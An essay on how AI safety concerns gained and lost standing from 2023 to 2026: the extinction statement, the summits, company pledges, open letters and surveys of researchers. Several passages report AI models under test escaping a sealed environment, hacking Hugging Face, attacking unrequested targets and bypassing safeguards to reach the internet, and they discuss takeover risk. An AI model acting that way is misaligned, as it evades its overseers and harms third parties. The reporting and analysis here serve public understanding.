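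This leaves out the danger that worries many people in AI safety most, one that is some years off but takes years to prepare for. Hendrycks compared it to Covid-19 in the press release, saying that most of the public had given no thought to pandemics beforehand and that it would have been better to have the institutions ready. The people who signed and went on building have a harder time escaping the first half of the dilemma. Altman had said in 2015 that somebody would build the technology anyway, which may explain why one company carries on but doesn't make the technology any safer.

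The three critics are more persuasive about power. They argue that a person using AI could do most of what people fear from a rogue system, and much sooner. In their view, the greatest risks in the history of technology have come from those who used it to gather wealth and control. The company heads on the list were in the best position to do this, and the regulations they favoured might entrench them. Altman supported government licences for makers of the largest models, which a rich company can obtain more easily than a new competitor. Lazar and colleagues distrust anyone who wants both to sell AI and to be in charge of protecting the public from it.

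This is a good reason to examine the companies' proposals closely, but it has little bearing on whether the danger exists. The same person can hold both concerns. The pause letter, which came from people who took extinction seriously, warned against leaving decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders".

Some people suspected that the company heads didn't believe the warning. The Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether it was a marketing ploy, since a product that might end the world sounds very powerful. Altman had voiced the fear in February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, so he didn't invent it to sell ChatGPT. Most of the professors who signed had nothing to sell. The warning may still have been useful to the companies, even if it was sincere.

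Andrew Ng raised the simplest objection. In *Existential Risk?* (Ng, 2023), a letter to his readers a week after the launch, he wrote that he respected Hinton and Bengio but didn't understand how AI could lead to extinction. His Mars comparison of 2015 had been about timing instead. He also pointed out that Musk, Gates and Hawking had given similar warnings years before, though he conceded that prominent scientists now agreed with them. He planned to talk to people who disagreed with him and report back.

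In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had described how AI could cause human extinction, and researchers had been arguing about the steps in his account for nine years. The statement included none of those steps, because even one would have driven away some signatories. Leaving them out made the list of names impressive, but it also left Ng with no argument to examine.

### Did extinction crowd out present harms?

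Researchers in AI ethics mostly objected that the statement was a distraction. According to Ng's summary, the linguist Emily Bender listed the real harms as discrimination, surveillance, a polluted information ecosystem, data theft and worker exploitation. Deborah Raji, who had compared the problems in the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with real accidents, said in June that science-fiction stories distracted people from problems they could start working on now. In October, Joy Buolamwini said that talk of hypothetical dangers diverts money and legislators' attention.

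Few of the people who argued about distraction had looked for evidence. A study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2023 looked for it in policy, web searches, Twitter followers, grants and the parallel with climate change. Its author worked in AI governance and acknowledged being closer to AI safety than to AI ethics.

For the searches, the study used Google data from January 2022 onwards and a simple model:

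interest in a topic = β × interest in existential risk + γ × interest in AI generally + everything else

If talk of extinction was a distraction, β should be negative for the topics and people associated with AI ethics. The study estimated β for fourteen of them, in standard deviations, and ten of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. Interest in existential risk seemed to raise interest in Bender (by 0.4) and in Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League (by 0.3), and to lower interest in copyright (by 0.3) and in "AI ethics" as a search topic (by 0.1).

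These numbers are weak evidence, as the study concedes. The model is reliable only if nothing else moves both kinds of search at once, and a Senate hearing could easily move both. The study's own check is also less reassuring than it looks. The same model gives an effect of only 0.1 on searches for Yudkowsky, even though his article in *Time* was one of the main events of that spring, so it might miss a real distraction too.

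The grants are more informative because Buolamwini's complaint was partly about money. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, after giving it $570,000 over five years in 2021. It also gave Gebru's new institute $1.1 million over two years, compared with an earlier $1 million over three years. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. These foundations were still committing money to AI ethics, though Ford may have begun preparing its grants before the spring, so they can't rule out a slower effect.

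The policy results were mixed. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, privacy and job losses, and Buolamwini herself called it quite comprehensive. At the British summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, which the study counts as some evidence of crowding out. The study also notes that leading advocates for AI ethics gained Twitter followers faster during the scare than before it.

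Experiments have since supported the study's general conclusion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested how different accounts of AI's dangers affect people's concerns. DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities, describes three online experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read dramatic warnings remained about as worried about present problems, and generally considered them more pressing. A favourable LessWrong post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, complains that Hoes dismissed the long-term danger as "sci-fi doom". Any bias she had probably ran against her result, which makes the result more credible.

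The distraction claim therefore looks wrong about the public but unproven about legislators. An online experiment shows what individuals think soon after reading something, not how a parliamentary committee divides its limited time between rogue AI and issues such as data privacy. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that the debate shouldn't be "either-or".

### What a signature meant

Signing the statement committed nobody to anything. Schneier and Krueger are both on the Center's list of signatories, and the statement's one sentence is compatible with the different positions they later took. Schneier backed away from it within two days and resolved to "learn not to sign on to group statements". Krueger went further than the statement, later telling a Canadian parliamentary committee that superintelligence was about five years away and that governments had to slow or pause AI development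 internationally. He suggested that they could, if necessary, get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them.

Hinton and Bengio also went further in 2025, when they supported a call to prohibit superintelligence, as The Daily Beast reported in *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. The ban could end only after broad scientific agreement on safety and "strong public buy-in". The second condition is close to what Lazar and his co-authors had wanted in 2023, when they asked whether any democratic majority wanted such systems.

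The list of signatories refutes what Hendrycks called a common misconception, even within AI, that there were only "a handful of doomers". It includes Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world, and hundreds of people can't all have read the word "extinction" as carelessly as Schneier did. Four of the people whom Struckman and Kupiec quote on the pause letter also signed the statement. One of them, Vardi, had objected to nearly every line of the letter but evidently found the statement easier to accept.

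The list doesn't show how many experts shared the view, because it includes only those who agreed to sign. Nobody knows how many people declined or never saw the invitation. The Center also published only names above a certain standing, so the length of the list depended partly on the organisers. The Stanford computer scientist Chris Manning believed that a "large, quiet majority" of AI researchers were building useful software and didn't share the fear, but he had no count either. Finding out would require a survey of researchers sampled regardless of their views.

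The people who promoted the statement had a more modest aim. In their announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs Top Academics*, they hoped it would move the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions people can voice in public without seeming absurd. It probably did, since reporters could now ask about extinction at the White House without being laughed at.

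Many members of the general public seem to have agreed with the statement, but not strongly. The Center's press release cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. Yet two and a half years later, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction had not produced lasting public mobilisation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that people worry more about AI when the messages concern subjects closer to home, such as jobs, relationships and mental health.

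## After the statement: summits, reversals and calls to slow down, 2023–2026

Acceptance of AI safety grew quickly for five months after the extinction statement, but it did not hold steady after that. On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The problems it listed included control "relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase few people outside the AI safety community would have understood ten years earlier.

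That same week Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, became head of safety at the American institute in 2024. Several leading companies agreed to let governments test models before release. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain limits, though they would set the limits themselves.

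Nobody at either summit accepted a duty that a court could enforce. Acceptance of AI risk can mean that people can raise the danger in public without losing their standing, that experts believe the danger is real, or that governments can punish companies for breaking rules about it. One can happen without the others. In 2016 Krueger's fellow researchers politely let him work on extinction risk, though they didn't worry about it themselves. At Bletchley, governments acknowledged a catastrophic risk but didn't regulate anyone.

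### Reversals at OpenAI, Oxford and Sacramento

On 17 November, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, explaining only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to reinstate him as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

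Many people assumed the directors had fired Altman out of fear of what OpenAI was building, partly because two of them had ties to effective altruism. The evidence for this is mixed. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI concluded that worries about product safety or the pace of development hadn't caused the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions.

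The result was bad for AI safety whatever the motive. Altman had said in 2022 that the board could cancel all equity if safety required it, but the board was never likely to do so if it couldn't even replace him against the wishes of his staff and investors.

In July 2023, five weeks after Altman signed the extinction statement, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out within four years how to control superintelligence. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the team's other members to different groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

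Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute had closed a month earlier. Oxford's philosophy faculty had decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, around the time ministers met at Bletchley to discuss a danger Bostrom had made famous. By the institute's account the quarrel was administrative, so the faculty wasn't passing judgement on extinction risk. But if Oxford had regarded the subject as an established discipline, it would probably have tried harder to keep its best-known centre.

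The clearest test of binding policy came in California, where the legislature had unanimously endorsed the Asilomar principles in 2018. In August 2024 it passed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed legal duties on developers of models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut their models down, and the state's attorney general could have sued those who broke the rules. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill.

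Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI and Google opposed it, although Altman and Hassabis had signed the same statement as Hinton and Bengio the year before. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting that it focused only on the largest models and so could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller ones that might be just as dangerous.

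Exactly a year later Newsom signed a weaker law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In Europe, the AI Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. These duties include assessing and reducing risks to society as a whole, and the European code of practice lists loss of control as one such risk. The EU and California thus advanced binding policy after 2023, but it never became a milestone in AI safety's rise to respectability.

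### Paris and the word "safety"

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Three weeks later France held the next summit in the series and called it the AI Action Summit. Vice-President JD Vance told the delegates that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety". Robert Atkinson had also used the word "hand-wringing" against Musk and Hawking in 2016. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. Britain said the text did too little on national security and global governance. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

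Within days the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither body closed, and the British institute continued to study how systems might escape human control, but it gave up work on bias and freedom of speech. Researchers in AI ethics therefore lost more from the British change than researchers in AI safety did, even though the government had dropped the word "Safety" from the institute's name.

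The Paris summit is still the clearest evidence that AI safety's rise to respectability was not steady. Governments that had happily put the word "safety" in a summit's name in 2023 avoided it fifteen months later, even though AI had become far more capable. An election and the prospect of investment were enough to change what officials wanted to say publicly.

### More signatures, and one withdrawn promise

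Warnings from outside government became stronger. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the call to prohibit superintelligence that Hinton and Bengio supported. Over 50,000 people had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, which describes the signatories as a bipartisan coalition. They included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Prince Harry.

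None of the heads of the leading AI companies signed. Apart from Musk, they had not signed the pause letter either, as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes.

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise it had made on its own in 2023 to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. According to reports by Semafor and others, its rewritten safety policy no longer required a pause when Anthropic lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a serious argument for this change, because a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But the Asilomar principle on race avoidance was written for precisely this situation, and Anthropic dropped the pledge as soon as keeping it threatened to be expensive.

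On 10 April that year, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that safety campaigners quickly condemned the attack, while many people outside the field cheered it on social media. A protest outside Anthropic's office the month before had drawn a couple of hundred people at most. Transformer suggests that the community had raised the alarm without first building a political movement that gave frightened or angry people something useful to do.

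### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their sealed environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. A week later employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace that progress. An early version had 1,171 signatories, and the number soon passed 1,200.

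In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz explained how the wording attracted so many people. The signatories asked for the means to slow down later instead of a slowdown now. They chose "pace" over "pause" or "shutdown" and didn't spell out how bad the worst outcome might be. Mowshowitz admired the letter and thought it said about as much as it could without losing signatures. The organisers of the extinction statement had solved the same problem by leaving out every remedy, whereas the employees included a remedy but softened the danger.

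Unlike the 2023 statement, the letter contains a request that a government could grant or refuse. Its signatories also had direct knowledge of unreleased models. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the cause as passing from academics and sceptics to the people who build the technology.

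Still, signing took less courage than the headlines implied. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the petition, and that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape its language. The signatories were also a small minority of these companies' employees, since Google and Meta are enormous. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, gave the familiar reason for signing, which was to help create "common knowledge".

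### September 2026

Early in September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared the response with earlier departures:

| Resignation | Date | Reported views of the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
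| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 100 million within days |

Leike, who had been far more senior than Coxon, had made much the same complaint. Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon found an audience already angry about data centres. Polls had shown opinion turning against them in February and March, and by the summer governors of both parties who had once welcomed the industry were restricting construction. He also describes what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Cascades spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so 100 million views are very little evidence of whether Coxon was right.

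The reaction inside Anthropic is better evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, publicly put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligence. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Three years after company heads and their critics had signed the same vague sentence, employees were publicly estimating the risk and criticising their own employer by name, apparently expecting to keep their jobs. The Republican senator Ted Cruz described the risk as "scary as hell".

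On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Within six to twelve months, he feared, a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps:

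- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote that Amodei was right and, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), reminded people that he had long been sounding the alarm.

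Amodei also explained why he hadn't supported a pause in 2023. He wrote that it "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how dangerous ones would behave. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about research, but the signatories of the pause letter had also wanted time for shared safety rules and outside auditors. Much of that work doesn't depend on how capable the models are, and Amodei's first two steps are a late start on it.

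His proposal also suits Anthropic. He writes that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which appeals most to a company that already has an advantage. The same could be said of the licences Altman wanted in 2023. But slowing down costs money even if everyone does it, and a purely self-interested leader would have had little reason to invite outsiders into the company.

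### The White House accord

Trump was unmoved. Within days of the essay he had declared that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he brought the companies to the White House, where Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of the text. Each company agreed to:

1. monitor its models in training and use, watching for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for models that break into other systems;
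2. have an internal team check that the monitoring works;
3. hire an independent outsider to check it again;
4. give a committee of its board the job of overseeing all this and making sure that problems get fixed.

The accord doesn't mention slowing down. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). On legislation, the signatories said only that it might make sense "over time". According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Amodei told reporters the accord was "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks, however, treated the matter as settled.

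Even so, a president hostile to regulation had signed a document asking companies to monitor the "alignment" of their models. Baker Botts also describes a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into several AI companies under existing consumer law. The inquiry can compel them to hand over documents whatever the accord says.

Trump also ordered federal agencies that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The word came from the AI safety community, where Bostrom had used it for a system far beyond the best human minds. The order applied it to a chatbot that helps people find government services.

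Basu also reports that Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus for a public share sale, set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Lawyers list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic thought such outcomes likely. But the idea had plainly stopped being embarrassing if a company could include it in a document meant to attract investors.

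### What moved, and when

The table gives a judgement on each episode. "Up" and "down" are relative to the position just before that episode, and a dash means no clear change.

| Episode | Permission to speak | Expert agreement | Binding policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley and the institutes, 2023 | Up | – | – |
| OpenAI's board crisis, 2023 | Down for effective altruists | – | – |
| Closure of the Oxford institute, 2024 | Slightly down in universities | – | – |
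| Breakup of the superalignment team, 2024 | – | – | – |
| Veto of SB 1047, 2024 | – | Open split over the remedy | A proposed law failed |
| Paris and the renamed institutes, 2025 | Down in government | – | Down in the US, with Biden's order gone |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Up across party lines | – | – |
| Anthropic's dropped pledge, 2026 | – | – | – |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Up inside companies | Probably up | – |
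| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Sharply up | Slightly up | – |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Up | Slightly up | – |
| White House accord, September 2026 | – | – | – |

Three rows are blank because they concern voluntary promises, which the companies had no legal duty to keep. The entries for expert agreement are the least certain, because letters and resignations come from people who already hold the view. In October 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British institute, put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026). That is a striking estimate, but one expert's number can't show what most experts think.

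Of the later events, *Pacing the Frontier* most deserves a place on a longer list of milestones. It won over a new group, as each event on the standard list is supposed to have done, and it made a specific request. Amodei's essay had more immediate consequences but was one man's work, and Coxon's post is remarkable mainly for its reach. The superintelligence statement is more likely to share the pause letter's fate, because it demanded something the companies have visibly not done.

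### After the November elections

Prospects for binding policy improved when Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. The day after the vote, Representative Yassamin Ansari said the party's first business should be a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had spent most of two decades trying to persuade specialists, had met Sanders at MIRI's offices in February.

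More modest proposals included independent audits, compulsory incident reports and a requirement that companies be able to switch their systems off. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on which of these might become law. It also cited a September poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. But in a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group.

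On 30 November, nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic voluntarily postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that no security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later ones. The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should be allowed to surpass human intelligence. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September, after one of them bypassed its safeguards and gained access to the internet.

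The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, tried to calculate what Anthropic's measures would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. The 14-day wait would have more effect, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks if it applied throughout the coming acceleration. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

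These figures are medians from the group's own model and very uncertain, and low numbers support the group's case for going further. Lifland and Amodei agree that AI could be catastrophic and that the industry is moving too fast, but disagree about a pause. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, while Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

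Christiano's view was closer to Lifland's. In lectures that month, which 80,000 Hours published as Christiano (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he said the chance of an AI takeover was roughly even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He thought they should probably slow down now. He was on the OpenAI Foundation's board by then, but was speaking for himself. In 2016 he and his co-authors had chosen not to dwell on such scenarios in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

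On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed the accord and agreed the first deadlines. The companies were to appoint an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of the year and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The White House said their board committees "will aim to" meet by the same date, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

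Congress can't easily replace these arrangements with law. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts hearings and subpoenas early in 2027, and House Democrats have already asked five companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, Democrats disagree about licensing and liability, and Trump can veto any bill that passes until January 2029.

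## What surveys of researchers show about the rise

Surveys come closer than letters and resignations to showing what most AI researchers think. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a forecasting project led by Katja Grace that began under MIRI. In its 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent. But support for safety research rose a great deal, mostly before 2020.

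### Bostrom's own survey

Bostrom had already run a survey while he was writing *Superintelligence*. He and Müller emailed four groups in 2012 and 2013 (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). They asked people to suppose that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

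| Group | Replies | Response rate | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 18% |

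The overall 18 per cent depends heavily on who answered. More than two fifths of the replies came from the second group, people committed to building general AI, some of whom had just attended a meeting on its risks. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that supplied the first two groups. Members of the Greek association and the most cited authors, who mostly did technical work, together averaged about 7 per cent.

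The invitation to the most cited authors said that the answers would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book and gave its full title, including the word "Dangers". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, refused to take part. "Even just formulating such a questionnaire is biased and is a waste of time", he replied. To check whether people like him had skewed the results by staying away, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents and pressed them to answer, and three did. Their answers didn't suggest that non-respondents expected advanced AI later than respondents did, but three people are too few to settle the question, and the comparison covered only expected dates, not the risk of catastrophe.

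Müller and Bostrom also mention a 1972 poll in which the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about an eventual machine "takeover", about half called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that futurists were not the only people who worried about this before 2014.

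### Four surveys, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts invites people who have published at leading AI venues to take its surveys, whatever they work on. It has asked about catastrophe in two ways. One question resembles Müller and Bostrom's and covers five outcomes, the worst of which is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Since 2022, AI Impacts has also asked directly for the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

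| Survey | Whom AI Impacts invited | Respondents (response rate) | Median, "extremely bad" | Median, extinction or disempowerment | Want more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 (21%) | 5% | Not asked | 47% |
| 2022 | Authors at the same two | 738 (17%) | 5% | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 (15%) | 5% | 5% | 70% |
| December 2024 | Authors at six venues | 1,580 (10%) | – | 10% | 72% |

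The fullest accounts of the first and third surveys are Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts published the fourth only in September 2026. The figures for it here come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), which doesn't give the "extremely bad" median. (AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this survey the largest conducted at the time, although the same page credits the previous one with 2,778 respondents.)

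The most useful comparison is between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, because ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement all arrived between them. The questions were nearly identical, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), but the forecasts moved earlier. In 2016, respondents had collectively given even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported that six years later the date had moved only to 2059. By October 2023 it was 2047.

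Researchers' estimate of the danger hardly changed between the 2022 survey and the one taken five months after the extinction statement. The median chance they gave of extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5 per cent. The mean rose from 15.7 to 16.2 per cent, but only 149 people had answered that version of the question in 2022, so the difference is far too small to matter. Their answers about when advanced AI would arrive did change, so the surveys could detect a change of opinion.

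The median answer doubled to 10 per cent in December 2024, but a small shift in opinion could have produced that increase. People answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump straight from 5 to 10. Portfolio reports that 51 per cent of the 1,489 people who answered any version of the extinction question said 10 per cent or more. If about 15 of those people had said 5 per cent instead, the median for all versions together would have been below 10.

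The means are steadier. Weighting the three versions used in 2023 by the number of answers gives

(1,321 × 16.2 + 661 × 19.4 + 655 × 14.4) ÷ 2,637 = 16.6 per cent

against 18.2 per cent for the three versions in 2024. If opinions were about as spread out as before, the standard error of that difference is roughly 0.8 points. The increase is therefore about twice its standard error. It may well be real, but it is small.

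Wording affects the answers at least as much. In 2023 AI Impacts asked one group how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and another how likely this was to result from human inability to control AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first and can't be more probable, but its median estimate was 10 per cent, against 5 per cent for the general question. Wording affects forecast dates even more. In 2024 respondents expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. That 56-year difference is about three times as large as the shift in the forecast over eight years.

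### When support for safety research grew

The share of researchers who wanted safety research prioritised more rose from 47 to 72 per cent, the only large rise in the table. (AI Impacts has also given the 2016 figure as 49.) Nearly all of that rise had happened by late 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so the public alarm of 2023 does not explain it. In late 2019 Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, put a similar question to researchers chosen in much the same way, and 68 per cent wanted safety prioritised more.

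Of the five events on the standard list, only Asilomar falls clearly between those two surveys. AI Impacts ran the first survey around the time *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out, so the paper may also have had an effect. But the fatal Uber crash and the evidence of bias in commercial face analysis also came during those years. Zhang and colleagues described AI safety as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". A researcher could easily want more of that without ever having thought about extinction.

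Support for prioritizing safety may have grown somewhat after 2019, even though the survey results stayed flat. All these surveys asked whether safety should have more priority than it had at the time. Because the field kept expanding, someone who answered "more" in both 2019 and 2024 was asking for a much higher level of priority the second time.

### Belief and willingness to speak

If researchers' estimates of the danger stayed about the same while the subject became respectable, perhaps what they were willing to say or support had changed more than what they believed. The 2016 survey fits this explanation well. Respondents read an excerpt of Stuart Russell's argument that highly advanced AI could pursue the wrong goals, and 39 per cent called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. The AAAI panel had been very sceptical of an intelligence explosion in 2009,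 but 29 per cent of respondents thought the argument for one was more likely right than wrong, and another 21 per cent thought the chances were about even. That same year, Krueger felt that strangers at conferences wanted to change the subject.

Despite these views, only about 8 per cent of the 2016 respondents thought Russell's problem was more valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI, and over 60 per cent thought it less valuable. Their position is coherent if advanced AI is 45 years away.

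By 2023, the share of researchers who called the alignment problem very important or among the most important had risen to 54 per cent. They seem to have come to take alignment more seriously without thinking catastrophe more likely, perhaps because they also expected more people to work on the problem. Belief could have risen sharply around the time of Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico conference, but nobody ran a comparable survey before 2016, so the surveys can't show whether either had an effect.

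Readers can also make too much of the 5 per cent figure. A respondent who has to spread 100 points over five outcomes may put 5 on the worst one because zero seems arrogant. The direct question avoids this problem and had the same median in 2022 and 2023, which makes the figure more credible. It doesn't show that respondents had given the question much thought.

Evidence about whether researchers say publicly what they think is mostly anecdotal. One example is the postdoc and the professor at Asilomar who hid the same interest from each other. Another is a post Jacob Coxon wrote when he left Anthropic, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), which said that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private. If so, anonymous estimates should be higher than public ones. A commenter on *existential risk from ai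 survey results*, a 2021 anonymous survey of people who worked on long-term risks from AI, considered this idea but found that it didn't fit the numbers, because three earlier surveys, also anonymous, had produced notably lower estimates. The choice of people to ask can explain that difference.

### Who gets asked, and who replies

The choice of respondents can affect a survey's results more than any other factor. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of an event at Harvard asked their audience a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' question before it began. The mean answer was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' figure in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, so its views cannot be treated as typical of other groups. Palisade Research's filmed interviews with twelve current and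 former laboratory employees have the same limitation, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* points out. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says that members of safety teams are over-represented.

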